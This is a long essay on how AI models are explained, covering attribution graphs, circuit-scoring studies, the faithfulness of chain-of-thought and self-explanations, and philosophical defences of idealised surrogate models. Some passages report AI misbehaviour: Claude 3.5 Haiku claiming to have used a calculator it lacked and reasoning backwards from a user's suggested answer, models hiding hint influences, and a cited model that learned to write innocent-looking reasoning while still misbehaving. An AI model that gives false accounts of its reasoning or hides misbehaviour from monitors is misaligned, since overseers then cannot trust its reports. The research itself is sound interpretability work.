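Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that comes from identified sources instead of error nodes or deleted nodes, weighted by each node's influence. A stricter measure, the replacement score, is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt. If every node in a chain gets 90% of its input from identified sources, completeness is 0.9, but 0.9³, or 73%, of the influence can be traced three steps back. For one prompt, a graph pruned at the default setting had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61.

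A graph of 55 nodes is still hard to read, so researchers group the nodes by hand. For example, three learned features respond to "digital" in different contexts, and the researchers treat them as one because only the initial D matters here. They also leave out parts they consider necessary but boring. They deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour the finished diagrams explain, so the scores above apply only to the larger graphs, not to the diagrams most readers see.

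### Testing the graph on the original model

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by changing the activation of a learned feature in that model and observing the effects. In the acronym example, reversing the activations for each word weakened the features for its first letter. Reversing those for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for "DA", as the graph implied.

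Šekrst and Geld describe a clearer case, in which Anthropic researchers asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a learned feature for Texas on the way to the answer, "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put in one for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld point out that the original model gave this answer, although the features came from the transcoder. If the replacement model had badly misrepresented how the original worked, the test would probably have failed.

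In broader tests across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues also found that the influence of one learned feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off in the original model. They then made the same changes in the original model and the local replacement. One layer later, the two models had changed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A claim about one step in a graph is therefore more trustworthy than a claim about a long chain of steps.

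These tests are easier to pass than they sound. The researchers usually changed whole groups of learned features, tried several ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect. To change the output, they often had to push activations well below zero instead of switching them off. The direct arrows were almost certain to pass because the experiments kept attention fixed, so the effect follows from the same weights that produced the arrow, and only the indirect effects were a real test. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge all this and call their validation very coarse.

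### What the graph leaves out

Some graphs miss the most interesting part of the computation because they take attention as given. For example, Haiku completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph correctly attributed this to the earlier "Sally" in the text, but didn't explain why attention picked out that word. Similarly, when Haiku correctly chose option B in a question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to the letter B and not to anything about 1945.

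Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap four months later. An attention head, one of the units that copy information between tokens, gives each earlier token a score. They wrote this score as a sum over pairs of learned features:

score = Σ aᵢ × bⱼ × mᵢⱼ + remaining terms

Here aᵢ is the activation of a learned feature at the current token, bⱼ is the activation of a learned feature at the earlier token, and mᵢⱼ is how strongly the head links the two. For "Aunt Sally", an important pair consisted of features for the names of aunts and uncles at both tokens. When the researchers removed this feature from "Sally" for the relevant heads, Haiku predicted common aunt names instead. For the multiple-choice question, they found learned features that mark correct answers, and moving these to another option changed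 Haiku's choice.

To trace individual heads, Kamath and colleagues gave up the transcoder's simple arithmetic for the MLPs, so the arrows through the MLPs may hold only for the prompt in question. Their method also does not automatically show why a head ignored all the other tokens, although a head's attention to one token depends on the scores of the others.

Graphs also omit inactive learned features, even when their inactivity explains the output. A graph of the perceptron would have the same gap for the refused applicant, because her total of 1 is below the threshold and nothing activates. In Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found features that promote declining to answer, which other features suppress when a question is about a well-known person. To find them, the researchers had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the invented "Michael Batkin". Finding such features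 without a hunch about which prompts to compare is still an open problem.

Explanations are also less complete for unusual prompts. When someone asked Haiku in scrambled spelling to write password-stealing software, it refused. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the source of the refusal because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. This is worrying because strange inputs like this are often the ones safety researchers most want to understand.

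A replacement can also go out of date when the model changes. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) describes an experiment that edited a single fact in a language model while keeping the old transcoder. The replacement score fell by about 0.3 on prompts about that fact and barely changed on related ones. Training the transcoder further on general text did not restore the score.

### The same output by a different mechanism

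Even a transcoder with no measurable error could work differently from the original. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, shows how this happens. The original model in the example takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each one. It does this with two neurons per number:

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

A transcoder trained on varied data learns the same solution. Olah then made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature, absent from the original, that detected this list and reproduced it. It did so because training penalises active features, and handling the common list with one feature incurs a smaller penalty than using three.

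Suppose the extra feature computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds the result to the first three outputs. For the input (1, 1, 1), it correctly gives (1, 1, 1). If the first number drops to 0.9, the original returns (0.9, 1, 1), but this feature alone would give (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). A test on the common list would show no error, but changing the list slightly shows that the transcoder combines three numbers that the original handles separately.

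As a remedy, Olah proposes training the transcoder to match both the original's outputs and how those outputs respond to small changes in the inputs. This removed the memorised feature in the toy example. Olah doubts that matching these responses perfectly would be desirable in a real language model, because superposition makes them messy. Having to imitate every layer also limits how much a transcoder's method can differ from the original's. Two sorting programs can produce the same sorted list in different ways, but if their memory matched after every step, they would probably have to be the same program.

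In real models, the pressure to simplify can have a similar effect. Ameisen and colleagues compared their cross-layer transcoder with a version whose learned features each write to only one layer. On an analogy between the capitals of Croatia and Denmark, the single-layer version produced a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into the first layer. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but it is wrong about how the original model works if that model really builds up "Copenhagen" over several layers.

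### Scoring circuits

Many researchers avoid trained replacements and search the original network for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that accounts for some behaviour. To score a circuit, they run the network with the circuit intact and replace the signals on every other connection with signals recorded on a different prompt (resampling), average signals or zeros. The closer the output stays to the original network's, the higher the score. Researchers call this score "faithfulness", but it compares only outputs, so it is closer to fidelity than to mechanistic faithfulness.

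In October 2026, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this score picks the better circuit. They ran four automatic search methods on four tasks, one of which was completing acronyms. They then compared pairs of circuits of equal size that the same method had found for the same task. The score measured how close the output probabilities were on 100 prompts. To judge which circuit was really better, they mostly counted how many of the original model's answers each reproduced on 100 other prompts, always with resampling. The table gives the share of pairs in which the score preferred the worse circuit:

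| Search method | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

With resampling, the standard choice, the wrongly preferred circuit usually reproduced only slightly less of the behaviour than the better one, with an average gap of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points depending on the search method. Some gaps were larger. When Geng and colleagues made their own candidates by editing known circuits, the gap was at least five points in 333 of 2,879 misrankings under resampling. With zeros instead of resampling, the average gap on one task was 25.5 points.

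Geng and colleagues attribute much of the misranking to the test itself. Replacing the signals outside a circuit also changes the circuit's inputs, so a high score may mean only that the circuit handles unusual inputs well. Restoring some of the original signals reversed the wrong preference in 96 of 100 misranked pairs. They tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair and required the reversal to hold on new prompts. This is good evidence that altered inputs can cause misranking, but it does not show what share of misrankings they cause. The two measures can also be expected to disagree sometimes, because a small change in probabilities can flip a close answer and a large one can leave a clear answer unchanged. Neither measure shows directly that a circuit is the mechanism the model uses.

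### Circuits that change with the analysis

A circuit can also depend on choices that have little to do with the model. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the search for circuits on three small language models and three tasks while varying the data and the settings. They measured

overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

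and found an average of 0.561 when they only resampled the example prompts. Paraphrasing the prompts gave more stable results, with an overlap of 0.799.

Changing the settings could have a far greater effect. One task was to complete a sentence with a year later than the one it mentions. When the researchers changed how the search combined scores across prompts and which signals it substituted, the overlap with a representative circuit fell to 0.086. Given the circuits' sizes, this means they shared 3 connections out of 35. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the model about equally often, on 20% and 19% of prompts. Another comparison gave an overlap of 0.071, but it is less informative because one of the circuits was a poor explanation, disagreeing with the model on 69% of prompts.

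Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum average overlap of 0.8 under resampling for calling a circuit stable. They leave open the possibility that a unique circuit exists, since larger samples and better estimates might reduce the variation. Their measure also treats all connections as equally important, so it could miss a stable core of important connections.

A circuit with a high score can also combine several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, searched for a single circuit on a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. The circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, where 1 means that it matches the full model. But the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the one for the box questions alone scored 0.12 on addition.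 The combined circuit was mostly two circuits put together, which could not be inferred from its score.

The same problem may arise within what people consider a single task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants that differed in wording, complexity or subject. Only 43 pairs had circuits that could be swapped with little change in performance. They propose grouping prompts by which connections in the network matter for them before searching for circuits, and treating the groups as hypotheses.

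Researchers disagree about what it means when several circuits fit the same behaviour. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can account for the same behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that differing circuits were interchangeable in models of up to 1.4 billion weights, while the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low, and less common when it is high. These results are compatible if networks contain some real redundancy. In that case, a circuit may be enough to produce the answer without being how the model produces it, and only an explanation of how the model produces it would give structural transparency.

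### Newer methods

Better transcoders have reduced the influence of error nodes. Transcoders trained with *CLT-Forge* (2026), a free software library, reached replacement scores of about 0.8 on two small open models. The best design in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reached 0.617, compared with 0.578 for an earlier one. Scores on different models are not directly comparable, but in both cases error nodes still accounted for a substantial share of the influence on the output.

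Another approach returns to using neurons as the units of explanation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how an open model with 8 billion weights makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly. They used a simplified version of the network to find these neurons but ran the final test on the original. The method uses no trained replacement and so has no error nodes, which removes one source of inaccuracy. However, somebody still has to work out what the 200 neurons do, and Ameisen and colleagues found neurons harder to interpret than learned features.

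Researchers can also change the model until its circuit is small. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) repeatedly removes the connections least important to one behaviour and trains the network to match its earlier outputs using the rest. The resulting circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those from the best standard method, and some were small enough for a computer to test every subset. This approach is similar to Rudin's advice to build a simpler model, although it simplifies only one behaviour. The circuit belongs to the altered network, and Senthil Kumar describes it as sufficient for the behaviour rather than a reconstruction of the published mechanism.

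Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, also from 2026, replace learned features with ordinary English. One copy of a language model turns a list of internal numbers into a short description, and a second copy tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. According to Šekrst and Geld, the recovered numbers capture 60–80% of the variation in the originals. They object that a description can identify an internal state without correctly explaining what it does, just as a fingerprint identifies a person without describing them.

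Anthropic's researchers tested some descriptions by changing the model's internal state. When Claude was between the two lines of a rhyming couplet, the description of its state mentioned a plan to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's internal state. The line then ended with "mouse" about half the time. So the state affected the rhyme, but it is harder to test whether "plan" is the right word for it.

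## When a language model explains its own answers

Most people who want to know why a language model gave an answer ask the model. The reply is quick and easy to read, but the model writes it the way it writes everything else, by predicting one token after another, and nothing in that process guarantees that the text matches the computation behind the answer. A self-explanation is another output that may itself need explaining, whereas LIME and SHAP calculate their numbers from a model's outputs and circuit tracing works from its internals.

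An explanation written after the answer cannot have caused it. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text can affect the answer, because the model draws on earlier tokens when it predicts later ones, but the text may omit important steps.

Many researchers still treat a model's written reasoning as evidence of how it reached its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of them, a method or safety argument depended on the written reasoning accurately describing the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

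### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, the method children learn at school.

The traced circuit works differently, using two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, with features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activating a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit exactly, because a feature that detects one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

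Lindsey and colleagues point out that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data. It learned to add through changes to its weights that made its answers more accurate, so nothing forced its explanations to match the way it adds.

The school method has perfect fidelity on every sum Haiku gets right, but it is not mechanistically faithful. It is useful for checking an answer but a poor guide to which sums Haiku is likely to get wrong. The traced circuit is itself only a simplified hypothesis, and Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

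Written reasoning is sometimes accurate. When Haiku wrote out how to find the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that it did compute the square root of 64. But it cannot directly compute the cosine of 23,423, and in one response it claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. In another test, the user suggested that the answer to the whole problem was 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the graph showed that Haiku had worked backwards from 4 to give the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, Haiku's reasoning ended at those instead.

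Barez and colleagues think that mismatches between a language model's written reasoning and its actual computation arise partly because the model computes along many paths at once, while text presents one step after another. They describe a case in which the written reasoning gives a triangle's longest side as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, without mentioning the correction. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep writing out their reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

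Written reasoning probably deserves more trust on hard problems, where the model may be unable to reach the answer without it. Even then, better answers do not prove that the model relied on what it wrote. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems after producing meaningless filler such as dots, apparently because the extra tokens allowed more computation.

### Influences that go unmentioned

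Researchers can test for omissions by planting an influence. *CRoS* (2026) describes one version, which starts with questions that a model answers correctly and adds a hint pointing to a wrong answer. Then

acknowledgement rate = (switched answers whose reasoning admits the hint's influence) / (all answers that switched to the hinted one)

Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen, Benton and others in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both are reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found rates of 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for a DeepSeek model without this training. So reasoning models seem to leave out less, but how often they acknowledge a hint depends heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an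 experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Newer models still omit influences on their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the reasoning with the answer text shown to the user in 10,506 cases where one of 12 open reasoning models had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of cases, the reasoning and the answer text differed in how faithfully they reported the hint's influence. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. A user who sees only the final answer may therefore learn less about what influenced it than the reasoning would show.

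Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked models why they had given an answer. When a hint had strongly affected a multiple-choice answer, the large model Qwen3.5-397B cited the hint 38% of the time. When the influence was a user's opinion about who had behaved badly in a personal dispute, the model never mentioned it. Training the model on explanations that experiments supported raised these rates to 70% and 61%. But the trained model also cited the hint in about 30% of the cases where the hint had made little difference.

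Barez and colleagues mention a warning that these tests can overstate unfaithfulness, and a high acknowledgement rate would not show that the rest of the reasoning is accurate. Newer models also follow planted hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to study. However, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unmentioned biases and illogical shortcuts in responses to ordinary prompts, without planted hints.

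### Predicting a model from its explanations

An incomplete explanation may still be useful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether self-explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next, using 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families.

The questions came from seven datasets. In six, each question required a yes-or-no prediction about a person, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. The seventh contained moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Mayne and colleagues paired each question with a similar one, which they call a counterfactual, making 7,000 pairs. In the six datasets about people, the second question used another real record that differed in at most two features. Using real records avoids impossible people, such as a patient in her thirties who went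 through menopause after 40.

Each model answered the first question and explained its answer. Five language models, four of which were also among the 18, served as predictors. They guessed how the model would answer the second question, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is the normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

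If explanations raise the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 80%, the NSG is 0.10 / 0.30, or one third, so the number of wrong predictions falls by a third. A score of 1 means that the explanations make every prediction correct, and a negative score means that they lower accuracy.

Explanations helped for all 18 models, with an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. The table gives some of the results, in percent. The last column is the share of explanations that Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them.

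| Model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | NSG | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 30.8 | 5.8 |

The smallest model did worst, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found a stronger effect of size on a different task, in which models had to edit an input so that their own answer would change. The success rate rose 12 points with each doubling in size.

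The NSG also depends on the predictor. Explanations raised the accuracy of the two strongest predictors by about 5 points and that of the other three by 11 or 12, which gives an NSG of about 23% for the strongest two and 33–36% for the others. Without explanations, the predictors guessed too often that a small change to the question would change the answer, and explanations helped partly by correcting this.

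The predictors were all language models, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such predictors can make predictions without using the explanation. Subtracting their accuracy without explanations removes much of this problem, but it does not show that a doctor or a loan applicant would gain as much from the explanations.

### Whether models know themselves better

A plausible explanation might help a predictor even if the model that wrote it had no special knowledge of itself. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. NSG was higher with self-explanations in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

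In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. In their explanations, GPT-5.2 stressed her short time at the company, and Sonnet stressed her low salary for someone of her age and education. A second question described a similar employee who had more education and had been there longer. GPT-5.2 predicted that this employee would stay, and Sonnet predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted both models' second answers when given each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when given the other model's.

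Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to information about themselves. The advantage is consistent but small. For the GPT-5 family, the NSG was 35.9% with self-explanations and 31.7% with explanations from other model families, so an outside model could supply 88% of the benefit. For the other families, it could supply a larger share.

Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage in a different test. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own and each other's behaviour, using the same amount of data in each case. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. They also trained models to write explanations of unexpected behaviour. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

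The two studies may be compatible. Mayne and colleagues asked for ordinary judgements, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease, where a textbook explanation will often match what the model does. Karvonen and colleagues looked for unexpected behaviour, where such an explanation is least likely to help.

### Good on average, unsafe in a single case

The NSG measures only the net improvement. Suppose predictors get 70 of 100 cases right without explanations and 80 with them. The NSG is one third whether the explanations corrected 10 predictions and spoiled none, or corrected 17 and misled predictors in 7 cases they would otherwise have gotten right.

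One of the moral dilemmas shows how an explanation can mislead. A self-driving car with failed brakes could continue into a barrier, killing the four men in the car, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue, explaining that a car should not actively swerve into people when the number of deaths is the same. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders, both models chose to swerve, again killing the men. A reader who trusted the stated principle would have predicted both models' second choice wrongly, though each model answered each version only once, so chance may have played some part.

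In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married manager earned more than $50,000 and gave her occupation as the main reason. It reversed the prediction for a Black, divorced manager who was otherwise the same, though its explanation of the first prediction had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Such cases do not seem to reflect a general pattern of hiding bias. In the income data, changes in education and occupation were more likely than other changes to involve highly misleading explanations, but changes in race, sex or age were not.

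Explanations don't cause all of the highly misleading cases. Some predictors may have been wrong before they read the explanation, and some models answer inconsistently. But if a model's rate is 7%, 700 of every 10,000 explanations will leave all five predictors with the wrong expectation, and nothing in the text identifies which ones. The models' stated confidence gives some warning. Explanations raised accuracy by 11.9 points when confidence was high and by 4.5 points when it was low, but the models reported low confidence in only about 2% of cases.

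The average NSG also varied by subject, at 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. An average from harmless questions also may not hold for a model with an incentive to mislead. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers penalised a model for reasoning that revealed misbehaviour. The model kept misbehaving but learned to write reasoning that looked innocent.

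Someone who needs to rely on a single explanation can test it by changing the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues did this after Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a piece of code that generates random numbers in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, which is good evidence that the names had caused it. A full investigation of this kind costs about $1–2. Karvonen and colleagues also gave a strong predictor three tools that read a model's internal state, including the natural language autoencoder, but none improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone.

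## Whether a false simplification can give understanding

People rationalise when they act for one reason and afterwards give another that sounds better. Haiku's claim to have carried the 1 looks similar, and some critics think surrogate models have the same fault. A surrogate works differently from the model it imitates, so its account of an output may be plausible without explaining the output.

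Babic, Gerke and colleagues raised this objection about medical software in 2021. They called post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" because they make people think they understand the model better when their understanding is only "ersatz". Babic and Cohen (2023), writing for lawyers, describe the algorithms behind such explanations as "insincere-by-design" and think the results are often of very little value to legislators.

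In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) sets out the "rationalisation objection" to surrogate models. The objection is that a surrogate computes a different function from the model it explains and sometimes gives a different output, and that an explanation with both faults probably gives no significant understanding of the model. The conclusion is that surrogates give no significant understanding. Fleisher accepts that surrogates have both faults, since, as Rudin says, a surrogate that always matched the model could replace it. But Fleisher denies that these faults rule out understanding, because some of the best explanations in science have them too.

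### False models in science

An idealisation is a deliberate falsehood in a model or theory, kept because it serves a purpose. The map of the London Underground, one of Sullivan's examples, shows winding tunnels as neat lines. The simplification helps passengers change trains, but relying on it to dig a new tunnel would be dangerous.

The usual scientific example is the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

The ideal gas law is PV = nRT, where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature and R a constant. If the temperature stays the same, halving the pressure doubles the volume, which helps explain why a balloon swells as it rises. Physicists can derive the law by assuming that molecules take up almost no space and do not attract one another, but no such molecules exist. The philosopher Catherine Elgin uses this example to argue that a model can be "true enough" for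 its purpose without being true.

A more accurate equation adds terms for the interactions between molecules:

PV / nRT = 1 + B(n/V) + C(n/V)² + …

B and C depend on the gas and its temperature. In a thin gas n/V is small, so the extra terms are close to zero. For carbon dioxide at room temperature and normal atmospheric pressure, they change the result by about half a percent. At high pressure the extra terms matter a lot, and physicists have to use another law.

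The philosopher Michael Strevens has an influential account of why the falsehood does no harm. He argues that an explanation may leave out or distort a factor only if the factor makes no difference to the outcome being explained. To test this, we remove the factor and check whether the rest of the explanation still implies the outcome. When the gas is thin, it still does without the interactions between molecules. Strevens thinks the false assumption is even useful, because setting the interactions to zero shows a physicist that they don't matter here. The longer equation is more accurate but makes this harder to see.

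Angela Potochnik is more permissive. She would allow a model to distort factors that do make a difference, if that helps people see one causal pattern among many. One of her examples is a model of vampire bats, which feed regurgitated blood to other bats that have failed to find a meal. Biologists explain how this evolved by treating it as a repeated game between two bats, in which bats that return favours do better in the long run. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Real bats reproduce sexually in finite populations, which affects how they evolve, but Potochnik argues that the model has to ignore such things to show the effect of returning favours.

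Jebeile and Kennedy (2015) report in *Explaining with Models* that most philosophers of science accept that idealised models explain, but disagree about how. The disagreement matters here because LIME often leaves out features that have a small effect on the output, and leaving them out is easier to defend on Potochnik's view than on Strevens's.

### Surrogates as idealised models

Fleisher holds that a person understands why something happened if she accepts an explanation that contains information about the relevant causal patterns and can use that information. A loan applicant might use it to work out what would have happened if her debts had been smaller. She does not need a complete or perfectly accurate account of the model to do this.

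Fleisher argues that LIME's false simplifications have the same benefits as those in science. A linear model is simple enough to calculate by hand. It also gives most features a weight of zero, which draws attention to those that matter. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that told wolves from huskies, and found that it relied on the snow in the background rather than the animals. The explanation was false in detail, because the network does not compute a linear function of image patches, but it was enough to show a developer that the classifier would fail on other photographs.

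LIME also concentrates on small changes to the case. A feature with no weight might reverse the decision if it changed enormously, but an applicant is more likely to care about a modest change in her income. Leaving out the large changes is like leaving sexual reproduction out of the model of the bats.

Because it is easy to invent a model that is simple and wrong, Fleisher treats these benefits only as evidence that a surrogate is a good idealisation, and also expects the surrogate to predict the original model's outputs well. Fleisher admits that many current uses of LIME and SHAP may not meet this standard, because the methods often disagree and people can manipulate them. In a talk, Fleisher (2023) applied the same account to those disagreements. *Idealization and Explainable AI* adds that the right idealisation depends on the audience and the explanation's intended benefit.

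I think the comparison with science is weakest when the audience is the public. A physicist who sees the interactions between molecules set to zero knows that molecules do interact, and takes the zero to mean that she can ignore their interactions. An applicant who sees a zero beside her age will probably believe that age played no part in the decision.

Fleisher also sets a stricter standard when someone is owed a justification. If a lender says that it refused an applicant because her low income made default likely, her income must really have driven the decision. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) goes further, arguing that explainable AI methods do not give a model's reasons, because a model has no recognisable concerns or beliefs. It recommends treating their outputs as causal explanations, partly to avoid creating false expectations. This seems right, because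 even if LIME shows that income lowered a score, the lender still has to argue that a low income is a good reason to refuse a loan.

### Telling idealisation from deception

Sullivan agrees that a surrogate model can't be rejected just for being false, but thinks Fleisher shows only that methods such as LIME are meant to idealise, not that they succeed. Some idealisations fail, including one in a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute, RIVM, built in 2021. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km and nitrogen from farms as travelling much further. The 5 km limit did not last, because it put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms.

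How far nitrogen travels from a road affects how much of the pollution comes from roads, so the model's limit on that distance was a harmful distortion. The same limit might have been harmless in a model that only estimated pollution beside a motorway. Whether a falsehood is acceptable therefore depends on the question people use the model to answer.

In Sullivan's SIDEs framework, researchers first decide what an explanation is for, such as understanding the model, finding bugs or advising an applicant. They then choose and justify a way of idealising that suits this purpose. One option is Strevens's, whose ideals are simplicity and isolating the factors that make a difference. Next, they turn the ideals of their chosen approach into rules they can test. Finally, they check what recipients take the explanation to mean. An explanation can fail at any stage, or because the stages do not fit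 together. For example, a surrogate might pass every technical test and still mislead applicants who do not know its limits.

To show what the rules might look like, Sullivan works out three candidates from Strevens's account. Write b for the model and e for the explanation:

- **Map:** b(x) = e(x) for every input x.
- **Elimination:** b(X − Y) = b(X) for every group Y of the features that e treats as irrelevant, where X is the full set of features.
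- **Prob:** the chance that one of the other rules holds for an input is above some threshold t.

Map requires the surrogate and the model to give the same output in every case. A surrogate could meet this requirement while relying on different features from the model. Elimination tests which features matter by removing those that supposedly don't and seeing whether the model's decision stays the same. It can hold for one decision and fail for another, so someone has to test each decision separately. Prob relaxes either requirement. Sullivan thinks this could be good enough for finding bugs, but an applicant wants to know the actual reason she was refused rather than the most probable one.

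LIME and SHAP fail the map test because they do not match the model perfectly. They might pass the probabilistic version if the threshold were low, but Sullivan suspects that even an 80% threshold is too low to establish what caused a decision.

Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested elimination directly, and relied instead on evidence that people can manipulate explanation methods. LIME and SHAP query a model with artificial cases. Slack and colleagues (2020) therefore built classifiers that used a sensitive feature such as race on real people but switched to a harmless one when a case looked artificial. The explanations then hid the feature that mattered most.

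That is a serious problem if the lender is dishonest, but it is weaker evidence about honest lenders, whose models are not built to detect artificial cases. The map test also seems too strict. The ideal gas law would fail it, because no real gas follows the law exactly and some deviate widely from it at high pressure. A fairer test would require close agreement within a stated range. So I don't think Sullivan has shown that LIME and SHAP usually fail as idealisations, though nobody has shown that they usually succeed.

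Sullivan's argument about counterfactuals is stronger. Defenders of counterfactuals say they cannot be false because they come from the model itself. But someone still has to select a few from the many that are true, and a selection that suits one purpose may not suit another. For example, a counterfactual that ignores the link between income and time in a job does no harm when the aim is to understand a model that treats the two separately, but when used for recourse it can lead to the bad advice that Barocas and colleagues warn about. Sullivan cites a review which found that most recourse methods do not try to represent how features affect one another in the world.

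Some researchers also test for the wrong purpose, evaluating recourse methods by whether users can predict the model's decisions rather than whether they can follow the advice. Useful advice may leave out the main reason for a decision, such as race. Sullivan would still allow a lender to give such advice, provided the lender makes clear that it is not an explanation of the decision.

One remedy Sullivan proposes is using several idealised models together. Chemists, for example, use two models of chemical bonds that make incompatible assumptions, because each is useful for different purposes. Using LIME and SHAP together could also make deception harder. Slack and colleagues found that attacks designed for LIME did not work on SHAP, although attacks designed for SHAP did affect LIME. But someone would have to decide how to weigh conflicting explanations, and giving people several at once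 can confuse them. Sullivan therefore thinks this approach may be useful only to engineers who audit models.

### The toy lender's surrogate

We can apply these tests to the linear surrogate for the refused applicant, who has a stable job and a missed payment. The surrogate's score minus the lender's real score is

(20J + 50P) − (20J + 10P + 40JP) = 40P(1 − J)

This is zero except for people with a clean record and no stable job. The tests give these results:

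| Test | What is tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Decisions for all four types of applicant | Fails for a clean record without a stable job |
| Map | Decisions for the three types used to fit the surrogate | Passes |
| Prob (with map) | The 100 past applicants | 90% agreement, so it passes at a threshold of 80% and fails at 95% |
| Elimination | The full surrogate | Passes, because it treats neither feature as irrelevant |
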